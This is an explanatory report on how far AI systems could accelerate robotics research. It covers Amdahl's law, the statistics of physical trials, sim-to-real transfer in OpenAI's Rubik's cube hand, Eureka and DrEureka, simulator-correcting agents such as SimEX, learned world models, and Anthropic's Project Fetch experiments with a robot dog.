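# Whether AI systems could accelerate robotics research on their own, and why physical prototyping is slower than software research

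## Why experiments on machines take longer than experiments in software

Robotics is the design, construction and control of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. The field advances mostly by experiment. Somebody proposes a change to a robot's body or program, makes it, runs the robot, measures what happened and chooses what to try next. This cycle is called the research loop. When the object of study is a program, coding agents (language models that write and run code, read the results and continue without step-by-step direction) can already complete the loop by themselves. It is harder to say how much of robotics research an AI system could do alone if it had all the computing power it could use.

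The question matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In many accounts of a fast takeoff, one lasting months or a few years, capable robots arrive shortly after capable AI. *And then we get the robots*, an essay in Inference Magazine, objects that these accounts imagine a superintelligent AI solving robotics but don't list the problems it would have to solve. It concludes that very good AI "should minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles", and that prototyping and manufacturing then determine how fast robotics advances. That is probably right, but "minimise" could mean cutting a ten-year programme to nine years or to six months, and a forecaster needs to know which.

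### Which layers of a robot are code

A robot's lowest layer is its mechanical parts: the frame, limbs, joints, and hand or gripper. Motors move the joints, usually through gearboxes, because an electric motor spins quickly with little force and a joint needs to move slowly with more force. Sensors measure where the limbs are and what surrounds them. Low-level control is the fast software that takes a target, such as an elbow angle of 40 degrees, and keeps correcting the motor commands until the joint reaches it. The policy is the layer above that, a program or neural network that turns sensor readings into movements.

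An AI with access to the robot's computer can replace the policy in seconds, and often much of the low-level control too, but someone has to change the limbs, motors, gearboxes and sensors by hand. Code can sometimes make up for a weak part. Depth cameras fail on glass and clear plastic, and *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a program called ClearGrasp that reconstructs the missing depth using an ordinary colour image, without a change of camera. The repaired depth raised the success rate for picking up transparent objects from 64% to 86% with a suction gripper, and from 12% to 72% with a two-jaw gripper.

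More training cannot overcome some other limits. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that must wash a cup and put it on a shelf. If the arm cannot reach the shelf, more training will not help, but moving the robot's base, changing its tool or lowering the shelf might. The limits of robot hands are harder to fix. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 tactile sensors and another has 94, according to figures that Inference Magazine takes from the newsletter Construction Physics. A policy cannot react to pressure that the sensors do not measure. Robot hands can also be weaker. An average man can lift 20 kg or more with each hand, while the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered research model, has a payload of 4 kg.

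Motors give little torque for their weight, react slowly, carry a lot of inertia and work badly when engineers shrink them to the size of a finger joint. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on replacements, including artificial muscles and an arrangement of magnets that does the job of a gearbox. It also funds work on touch sensing, including an electronic skin made with a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. An AI could help with much of this, for instance by suggesting where on a fingertip the sensors should go. It would have more difficulty predicting how a new skin material holds up after a month of hard use, and Inference Magazine doubts that simulation can replace physical testing for this.

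In a comment beneath the essay, a reader makes a good objection to the view that little will happen until hands and motors improve. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and a skilled operator can do a surprising amount of housework with one. An AI produced by an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in AI capability that would follow from AI doing AI research, should be able to pilot such robots at least as well. So today's hardware may be capable of far more than today's control policies get out of it. The objection is weaker when the research is about the hands and motors themselves, because somebody has to build a new hand before a human or an AI can pilot it.

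### One loop in software, one in hardware

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published an experiment in which a coding agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. In each experiment, the agent edited a single file, trained the model for a fixed time, checked a single score, and kept or discarded the edit. It found 20 changes that helped, and together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent needed no new parts, and it could undo a bad edit by restoring the old version of the file. Karpathy thinks the method will work for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", but measures of a robot's performance tend not to be.

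Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a softer fingertip would help its robot hold wet cups. An AI could do most of the design work, which involves drawing the part, checking that it fits and estimating how the rubber will deform. The laboratory then orders the rubber, and perhaps a small sensor to go inside, and waits for delivery. A technician casts the part, fits it, reroutes a cable and recalibrates the hand. In each trial, the robot reaches for a cup no faster than its arm can safely move. The experiment then needs a reset, which means returning the robot and its surroundings to a starting state, in this case with a wet cup on the table. It also needs verification, which means deciding from measurements whether the trial succeeded. For example, the laboratory has to decide whether a cup that slid two centimetres and then stayed in the hand counts as a success. After enough grasps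 the fingertip tears, and the laboratory has to repair or redesign it.

Small jobs add time to physical experiments. When testing hand-assembled robots, *RoboBuilder* (2026) allows half an hour for each robot on each test course for repairs, resets and filming alone.

Testing a new policy on an existing robot requires trials, resets, verification and occasional repairs, but no ordering, fabrication or assembly. An AI that works only on policies therefore has a much shorter cycle of physical experiments than one that designs gearboxes. A single figure for the length of that cycle across robotics research would be misleading for both.

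Even short experiments on a robot need careful design to stay short. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot for researchers who normally work only in simulation. It costs about $2,200 in parts and learns to walk from its own physical experience in roughly an hour. Much of its design avoids delays that don't occur in simulation. The robot runs off a wall socket, so no one has to swap batteries, and its legs are 3D-printed, so a broken one is quick to replace. The task also avoids most resets, because the robot is rewarded for moving in one direction, and once it walks out of a circle, the rewarded direction flips and it learns to walk back. A $500 version uses plastic gears, but its motors wear and overheat more easily. Lupu and colleagues add that building and debugging a robot before the first successful experiment can take up a good part of a researcher's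 stay at a laboratory.

Software experiments avoid most of these delays because a researcher can copy a program onto a thousand computers, pause it, log every variable, and restore its earlier state after a crash. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that improve themselves, explains why little of this carries over to robots. A robot acts in continuous time and cannot pause the world while it plans. It gets only a partial and noisy record of what happened. Resets take money and effort, some actions cannot be undone, and a bad trial can injure a person or wreck the machine.

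The noisy record makes it harder to choose the next experiment. Suppose the gripper closes and the cup is not in it. Gao and colleagues list the possible explanations: the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was wrong for that cup, or the movement came too late. Each calls for a different repair, and the failure alone does not show which is needed. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an automated researcher that guesses wrong will edit the wrong module. One that mistakes a failure for a success may keep a harmful change and build on it. Better reasoning helps with diagnosis, and so do more sensors and trials, but those require more work on the physical robot.

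Researchers can avoid some of these delays by using a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move. They can copy and pause simulated experiments, and reset them without manual work. But a robot may perform differently in the world than in the simulator, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. Some projects have overcome this gap impressively (OpenAI used simulation to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube), but a laboratory still has to run the robot to find out whether a policy works outside the simulator.

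Software research also involves waiting. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The main takeaway was that computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck. An AI with as much computing power as it could use would avoid that shortage, but it would still have to wait for parts to be delivered.

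### What faster thinking does to the length of a cycle

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, puts a number on this kind of limit. It was originally about computers in which engineers speed up one component and leave the rest alone. Let s be the share of the total time that nobody accelerates, and k the factor by which the remainder gets faster. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k).

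Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 40 hours of thinking and coding and 60 hours of physical work. If an AI did the thinking and coding 100 times faster, those 40 hours would shrink to 0.4. The whole cycle would then take 60.4 hours, which is only about 1.7 times faster. Even instantaneous thinking and coding would save only another 24 minutes.

The result depends almost entirely on s. If 10 of the 100 hours are physical work, the same AI speeds up the cycle about nine times; if 90 are, it speeds it up by 11%. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to new airliners. He supposes that AI can address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, and that the rest is prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators, supply chains and factories. Even perfect AI would then give a gain of only 1.4 times. He calls the analysis simplistic. The formula is exact,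 but the 30% is a guess, so the 1.4 is no more reliable than that guess.

A more serious objection to using the law this way is that it describes only one cycle, while the time it takes to get a working robot also depends on how many cycles the project needs. A researcher who thinks harder before building should build fewer failed prototypes. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum post on AI timelines, argues that a slow step can slow down a complex process, but grants that superhuman skill at choosing experiments could make up for some of the delay.

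Because thinking takes this AI so little time, it makes sense for it to think more in each cycle to avoid bad prototypes. Suppose a human team would need ten cycles of 100 hours each. The AI does ten times as much thinking per cycle as the team, which takes it 4 hours, so each cycle lasts 64 hours. If the extra thought cuts the number of cycles from ten to four, the project takes 256 hours instead of 1,000, which is nearly four times as fast. If the first prototype works, the project finishes almost 16 times as fast as the human team's.

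People disagree mainly about how far the number of prototyping cycles can fall. According to Inference Magazine, this depends mostly on how good physics simulation can get, and whether it could, for example, find the best arrangement of magnets in a robot's shoulder while also trading off weight, durability and ease of manufacture. An AI might need only one prototype where the physics is well known. But if the research aims to discover something unknown, such as how long a new artificial muscle lasts, the AI would still have to collect data, though reasoning may show it how to collect less.

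Running trials in parallel shortens the 60 hours. If 50 of those hours are trials and the laboratory spreads them over ten robots, the trials take 5 hours and the whole cycle takes 15.4, which is 6.5 times shorter than the original. Laboratories already do this. Gao and colleagues describe a project in which sixteen two-armed robots collected about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours, and the ENPIRE project had AI agents run experiments on eight real machines. But each additional Open Ant costs $2,200 and someone has to assemble it, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing. Extra robots also don't help a laboratory test a redesign that depends on a result it does not have yet.

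### How many trials it takes to see an improvement

Trials take up so much of the physical time because robots succeed and fail partly by chance. In a pancake task described in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), but a standard analysis still left an 11% probability that the lower-scoring policy was better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

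Chance affects simulated robots too. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs ten trials per task, so a measured success rate is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for comparing policies on a single task. The additional 90 trials take computer time in a simulator, but on a physical robot each one requires a reset.

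A textbook formula gives the number of trials needed. Let p and q be the two success rates and m their average. The number of independent trials for each policy is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the two policies are equally good, the test will wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60% and 70%, Gao and colleagues give about 356 trials per policy, and the formula gives about the same number. The table adds two harder comparisons and a time for each. It is illustrative and assumes one minute per trial, including the reset.

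| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per policy | Time per policy on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | about 356 | 5.9 hours |
| 90% and 95% | about 435 | 7.3 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | about 4,670 | 78 hours |

Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.5%, but confirming the second improvement takes more than ten times as many trials. Measuring progress therefore takes longer as robots get better, which is a reason to doubt that progress will speed up towards the end.

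Karpathy's method would transfer badly to robots if copied without changes. Testing 700 candidate policies with 435 one-minute trials each would keep one robot busy day and night for about seven months. In practice, researchers would need far fewer trials, because most candidates are bad enough to be rejected after a few, and a large improvement takes far less evidence to detect than a small one. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies face the same starting conditions, are enough to distinguish policies 20 points apart.

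Better statistics also help with close comparisons. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as there is enough evidence, and Gao and colleagues report that such a test can save up to 32% of the trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that combining real trials with matching simulated ones can save up to a quarter of the trials when the simulator's results closely track the robot's, but none when they don't. An AI could apply all of these methods on its own. The savings are worthwhile, but far smaller than the hundredfold gains available in thinking and coding.

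Automating the resets and the scoring helps more. AutoEval, another system in the survey by Gao and colleagues, runs about 850 trials of drawer tasks in 24 hours on a single robot station, with three human interventions. At that rate, the comparison of 90% with 95%, which needs some 870 trials across the two policies, takes about a day. The system scores trials with a learned classifier, which its developers use once its accuracy passes 95%. A classifier that is wrong in up to one case in twenty can obscure a five-point difference, so people still need to check a sample of its scores against what the drawer did.

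## OpenAI's robot hand and Eureka: how far simulation can replace physical trials

Even when a laboratory resets and scores its trials automatically, its robots' available hours limit how many it can run. Simulation removes that limit and is the main way to turn computing power into robot experience. How many physical trials it can replace depends on the size of the sim-to-real gap.

### What a physics engine computes

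The core of a simulator is a physics engine, a program that moves a set of bodies forward in small time steps. Most engines for robotics treat the robot's links and the objects around it as rigid, so a position, an orientation and the velocities of both describe each body completely. In every step, the engine adds up the forces from gravity, motors and contacts, and then updates the velocity v and position x of each body:

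v_new = v + Δt × F / m

x_new = x + Δt × v_new

Here Δt is the length of the step, F the total force and m the mass. Rotation follows similar equations.

Contact is the difficult part to simulate. When two bodies touch, the physics engine has to find forces that stop them from passing through each other. It does this only approximately. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, lets bodies overlap slightly when a force presses them together. Friction is also approximated, usually by a rule that the sideways force cannot exceed a number μ times the force pressing the surfaces together. A real fingertip deforms where it touches a cup, and its grip changes with moisture, dirt and wear, but the rule represents all of that with a single value of μ.

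A simulator can run faster than real time because a step that represents 1/120 of a second takes only as long as the arithmetic. A graphics processor (GPU) can also do that arithmetic for thousands of copies of a simulation at once. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) shows 4,096 copies of a football-playing robot learning to jump. Older systems calculated the physics on ordinary processors and ran the neural network on a GPU, so they constantly had to copy data between the two. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), keeping everything on the GPU cut training from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single GPU.

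The gain is much smaller for soft objects. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robotics, computes 2.03 million steps a second when it runs 8,192 copies of a pole-balancing cart on one GPU. When the task is to push a soft object, it computes 8,860 steps a second, and running more than about 512 copies doesn't increase that rate. If each step covered 1/120 of a second, the GPU would produce 4.7 hours of simulated experience per second with the cart and 74 seconds with the soft object.

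### OpenAI's hand and the Rubik's cube

In 2019 OpenAI got a Shadow robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube with a policy trained only in simulation (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to make those turns without dropping the cube. The policy learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward function, the code that scores what happens in a trial, gave credit for moving the cube closer to the next goal, added 5 points for reaching it and subtracted 20 for dropping the cube.

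The team first made the simulated hand move like the real one. This is system identification, which means choosing the simulator's parameters so that simulated motion matches recorded motion. The team sent the same series of commands to both hands and compared the joint positions. Let q(t) be the recorded position of a joint at step t, q_sim(t, λ) the simulated position when the simulator has parameters λ, and T the number of steps. System identification looks for

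λ* = the λ that minimizes √( (1/T) × Σ (q(t) − q_sim(t, λ))² ).

Calibration picks the parameters that keep the simulated joint's motion closest, on average, to the recording. It can't start until somebody has moved the real hand and recorded the motion, and the parameters are valid only for that hand in its current condition.

The cube was harder to match. The simulated version consisted of 26 rigid pieces, and with perfectly sharp edges it was so unforgiving of misaligned faces that the team bevelled every edge by 1.425 millimetres. They calibrated its physics only roughly. For the rest they relied on domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators with different parameters. If R(π, λ) is the reward that policy π collects in a simulator with parameters λ, and P is the distribution from which training draws those parameters, then domain randomization looks for

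π* = the π that maximizes E[R(π, λ)], with λ drawn from P.

E stands for the average, so the aim is the best average performance over the whole distribution. A policy that works only when the cube weighs exactly 90 grams will score badly.

In an earlier project, OpenAI had spent months going back and forth between simulator and robot to choose P by hand. The new method, automatic domain randomization, started from one calibrated simulator and widened a parameter's range whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range. By the end, the simulated cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8). The policy also had a memory, so it could adapt during a trial. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones.

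Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A laboratory would need 26,000 real hands running for half a year, without stopping or breaking, to collect that much.

On the real hand, the best policy got through half of a full scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy got through half of the scramble twice and never completed it.

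A simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, shows how badly a simulated score can mislead. A policy with hand-tuned randomization averaged 42.5 successes in a row in simulation, out of a possible 50, and 2.7 on the robot. A policy that trained for equally long with automatic randomization averaged slightly fewer in simulation, 40.5, but 13.3 on the robot. Anyone who went by the simulated scores would have picked the wrong one. (The simulated test used the same hand-tuned settings on which the first policy had trained, which probably flattered it.)

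Results from physical trials can also go out of date. When Akkaya and colleagues reran a policy from their earlier project, it averaged 4.0 successes on the robot, down from 18.8. They presume the drop came from changes they had since made to the hand and the simulation.

### Eureka and DrEureka: language models set up the training

OpenAI's engineers still wrote the reward function themselves. This is slow work, and in one survey 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they did it by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which cites the survey, had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function instead.

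GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one. It then gives GPT-4 the best candidate, along with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. Eureka does five rounds in each of five separate runs, producing 400 reward functions per task without human editing.

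The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Combined with staged training, the rewards also got a simulated Shadow hand to spin a pen, which no hand-written reward had achieved. But GPT-4 wrote rewards for goals that people had defined, since they had supplied the final measure of success for each task.

These experiments took place in simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a real four-legged robot failed to walk with a policy trained on a plain Eureka reward. In a simulator, a policy can often score higher by straining the motors or moving unnaturally, and nothing breaks. DrEureka therefore prompts GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, such as a penalty for high motor torque. GPT-4 also chooses the ranges for domain randomization, guided by tests that vary one simulator parameter at a time to find how far it can go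 before the first policy stops working. Without this guidance, 15 of 16 policies moved so violently that the team counted them as zero, and many tripped the robot's power protection.

| Task on the real robot | Human-designed | DrEureka, average | DrEureka, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (target 2 m/s) | 1.32 m/s | 1.66 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds | 3.24 radians | 4.67 radians | 9.39 radians |

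The last column somewhat overstates DrEureka's advantage, because it reports the best of 16 configurations while the human designers had one. DrEureka's averages are still better than the human results. Choosing the best policy is a bigger problem for an AI doing this research alone. Ma and colleagues found it difficult to tell from simulation which of the 16 policies was best, so they tested all of them on the real robot.

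### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

The same table suggests that walking tolerates more error than turning the cube. The average DrEureka walking policy reached 91% of the best one's speed, but the average cube policy turned the cube only half as far as the best one. Ma and colleagues explain that the cube task leaves very little room for error, so policies tend to do either very well or very badly.

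A walking robot touches the ground in a few places with hard feet. If a foot slips by a centimetre, the robot's sensors register the tilt of the body and the policy can correct it in the next step. An error in the simulated friction usually makes the robot walk less efficiently but doesn't make it fall. DrEureka trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, although the simulator could not model the soft, bouncy ball faithfully. In the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person for safety, the robot stayed on a real ball for 15 seconds on average. In outdoor tests it balanced for more than four minutes.

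Handling objects gives a policy fewer chances to recover from errors than walking does. Suppose a grip holds a wet cup only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.30. If the simulator uses 0.32 but the real value is 0.28, the grasp will hold in simulation and the real cup will fall. Similarly, a position error of half a millimetre will jam a peg that has a tenth of a millimetre of clearance in its hole, while the same error under a robot's foot makes no difference.

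Soft objects such as towels are also hard to simulate because they can bend almost anywhere. The engine has to track many connected points, rather than the one position and one orientation it needs for a rigid block, so soft simulations run much more slowly. Small errors also build up, since a crooked first fold changes the starting shape for the second.

### Coding agents that correct the simulator

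OpenAI and DrEureka trained each policy in simulation across a range of plausible physical conditions, then ran it on the robot unchanged. Newer systems correct the simulator after each real trial. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent make these corrections with very few trials.

The agent first builds a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph, a description of the objects and a library of 3D shapes. It practises there on tasks it invents, and writes a toolbox of functions for seeing, grasping and moving things. Then it gets five trials on the real robot. After each one, it runs the same program in the simulator and compares the outcomes. If, for example, the real gripper slid off a plate and the simulated one did not, the agent changes the simulator until the simulated gripper slides off too. It writes four possible repairs to its toolbox,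 tries them in the corrected simulator and decides which, if any, to use in the next real trial.

SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 final tests on the real robot: 10 of 10 at putting plates into a box, and 8 of 10 each at folding a towel and scanning barcodes. An agent trained only in simulation succeeded in 2 of 30. The best competing method, a version of ENPIRE that learned from five real trials without a simulator, succeeded in 3. This comparison puts ENPIRE at a slight disadvantage, because it is designed for long sequences of real trials.

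The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task. On the barcode tasks, each of the four parallel copies of the agent spent 5.4 hours thinking during simulated practice, and the repairs took another 31 minutes. Robot time is therefore less than 3% of the total, even without counting the simulations' running time. By Amdahl's law, an AI that thought and simulated almost instantly could learn such a skill more than thirty times faster. This is good evidence that physical trials need not be the main delay in developing new policies for an existing robot.

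The calculation leaves out most of the verification, as well as the resets, which a person did by hand. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. By the formula in the previous section, confirming an improvement from 80% to 90% takes about 199 trials of each version. At two minutes per trial, that is more than six and a half hours per version, compared with the ten minutes of robot time it took to learn the skill.

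Better models help SimEX learn. In tests where a different simulator stood in for the robot, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised SimEX's success on barcode tasks from 67% to 82%. Towels remained harder than rigid objects. SimEX succeeded in 94% of attempts with plates in these tests, but in only 11 of 25 and 8 of 25 attempts at two versions of folding a towel in half.

Other agents build simulations from recordings. In *Agentic Real2Sim* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), agents start with video of a robot handling objects. They identify the objects, reconstruct their shapes, guess their materials and weights, and assemble a scene in which the recorded movements should produce the recorded result. This worked for 242 of 500 recordings (48.4%). The standard was fairly generous, since a replay passed if any one of three AI judges gave it at least 8 out of 10.

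A stronger language model did not raise that figure. On 100 recordings, the small open model Gemma 4 31B succeeded 48 times, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 43 times and cost 31 times as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the room for improvement is in the vision and simulation tools that the model calls, though an AI could write better versions of those tools.

Where the conversion works, the simulation is useful for predicting real performance. Across six pick-and-place tasks, policies' success rates in simulation and in reality had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But the system shifts the simulated object slightly until the robot grasps it, and nobody checks the guessed weight and friction directly. A simulation can therefore reproduce the recording even though its physics is wrong, and then give inaccurate results when the robot tries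 a different grasp.

Building these simulations took a median of 46 minutes per recording in an outside test in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026). In *RoboSimStudio* (2026), the coding agents Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra worked from a smartphone video, and each took about an hour to build a simulation of two robot arms wiping a bar with a soft sponge. RoboBuilder, in which AI agents design new robots, corrects its simulator with bench tests.

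### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces a physics engine's equations with a neural network. The network learns from recordings of robots to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The method is attractive for things that physics engines handle badly, such as a bending towel, because nobody has to write equations for them.

Researchers want to use such models to test policies without a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) states the goal as a formula. Let S_real(π) be the success rate of policy π in real trials and S_wm(π) its success rate in the model's predicted video. A good model has a high

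ρ = Corr(S_real(π), S_wm(π)),

the correlation between the two across a set of policies. Recent results are impressive. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies.

A model's predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones even if it often predicts success where the real robot fails. The line that *ProWorld* fits to its results implies that a policy that never succeeded in reality would still have scored about 18% in the model. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced this to about 11%. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other models tended to show the task completed after a failed grasp. It cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but it checked against a physics simulator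 rather than real robots.

Small average errors can be misleading too. The model in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) estimated the success rates of seven policies to within 4.8 percentage points on average. But the published percentages imply that only 9 of the 105 real attempts succeeded, and the model reproduced 3 of those 9. It also replayed movements recorded in real trials, so the laboratory had already run the trials that such a model is supposed to make unnecessary. *WorldFailBench* (2026) adds that the most accurate model for one task may not be the most accurate for another.

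These simulation errors matter more when an AI searches for policies. An agent that tests fifty thousand policies in a flawed simulation and keeps the highest-scoring one is likely to choose a policy that succeeds only because of the flaw, while a person who tests five may avoid this by luck.

### Whether enough computing power makes physical trials unnecessary

The best argument that simulation can replace physical trials comes from domain randomization. Given enough computing power, an AI could train a policy on so many different simulated worlds that the real one would be just another variation. OpenAI's robot hand never touched a real cube during training, and the yoga ball experiment shows that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate.

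However, a simulator can only contain physics that someone has modelled or measured. An AI can randomize the friction of a rubber fingertip between 0.2 and 1.2 without knowing the true value, but it can't randomize how the rubber becomes sticky with use unless the simulator has a parameter for that. OpenAI tried to cover such gaps with random disturbances, which should help more when the missing effect resembles a push than when it changes how a material behaves. Wider ranges can also make a robot perform worse. When Ma and colleagues used the full range of every parameter instead of GPT-4's narrower choices, the robot's average speed dropped from 1.66 to 1.43 metres per second because it had learned to use too much force.

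A very capable AI could put far more physics into its simulators than today's engineers do. It could draw on every published measurement of rubber, and perhaps calculate the behaviour of new materials from their chemistry. That would probably close much of the gap between simulation and reality for rigid parts and familiar materials. But someone would still have to measure how tight the third tendon is on a particular hand in a given week, although the measurement may be quick. SimEX went from 2 successes in 30 to 26 with the help of five real trials per task, so the number of real trials an AI needs to learn a skill may fall very low without reaching zero.

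Simulation is less able to replace physical trials in research on the hardware itself, because a simulator that doesn't model fatigue can't show when a tendon will snap. While OpenAI's policy was gaining its 13,000 years of simulated experience, parts of the real hand kept breaking. The team worked with the manufacturer to strengthen them, fitted a larger pulley that more than tripled the life of a wrist tendon, and upgraded the tensioners so that finger tendons lasted five to ten times longer.

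## Project Fetch: an AI model programs an unfamiliar robot

A laboratory that buys a finished robot doesn't have to design tendons or gearboxes, but it still has to connect a computer to the robot, read its sensors and write code to make it do useful tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has twice measured how much AI speeds up this work, using a four-legged robot and a beach ball.

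### Two teams in a warehouse

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first experiment, which took one day in August 2025. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers took part. None was a robotics expert, although a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions in high school. The organizers split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude.

Each team had to get its robot to bring the ball back to a patch of fake grass. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and fetch the ball with a steering program they had written. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

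The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude followed bad advice, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organizers eventually gave them a hint, but one member did not get usable lidar data until near the end of the day.

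Once it had a camera connection, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster than the Claude team. It also took less time to write software that tracked the robot's position. The Claude team's steering program was easier to use because it showed live video, while the other team's showed only occasional still images. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, and some of it was a distraction. At one point it had a position tracker that worked except that the map was flipped. The team switched to a different method instead of flipping the map back, and returned to fix the original after the new method failed.

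### Claude without the team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It got stuck trying to connect to the robot. A follow-up, also called *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), reported a new attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved the agent's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. Ilie and colleagues left out the tasks that needed a person at the controls and ran the rest three times.

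| | Team without AI | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four tasks and one more | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was almost 38 times as fast as the team without AI and 19 times as fast as the team with Opus 4.1. The human teams had struggled to choose between different ways of reading the sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly found the best one. Much of its code also worked the first time. But it chose a poor algorithm for detecting the ball, which probably explains why one of the three detection trials took much longer than the others.

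The line counts are a poor measure of speed. The team without AI wrote only slightly more code than Opus 4.7 but took far longer, because it spent most of its time finding out what to write.

Connecting to a robot may soon take even less work. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate any device with a programmable interface. If manufacturers adopt something like it, the connection problem that took up one team's whole morning could mostly disappear.

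By Amdahl's law, faster programming shortens a project only a little if physical trials take up most of it. Suppose the five tasks in the table take 264 minutes of a 40-hour project and trials take the rest. Cutting the tasks to 12 minutes would save 4.2 hours, or about a tenth of the project.

### Why the ball did not come back

Opus 4.7 could line the robot up behind the ball to knock it towards the start, but it controlled the knocks poorly, and the ball didn't get back to the grass. The Claude team's program had failed at the same point in 2025. People steering by hand had got the ball back with some practice. They saw the ball drift, worked out how the drift related to their last command, and adjusted the next one.

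Engineers call this closed-loop control: the controller measures the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. A simplified example shows why it can go wrong even when the code has no bugs. Let e_t be the ball's sideways distance from the line home after push t. Suppose that each push tries to correct a fraction K of that distance, but the program's measurement is one push out of date. Then

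e_{t+1} = e_t − K × e_{t−1} + w_t,

where w_t is the random part of the push, such as a bounce or a slipping foot. Say the ball is 40 centimetres to the left in both of the first two measurements, and ignore the randomness. If K is 1, the ball's next positions are 0, 40 centimetres to the right, 40 to the right again, 0 and 40 to the left, and it goes on swinging like this forever. If K is 0.25, the ball is within 10 centimetres of the line after four more pushes.

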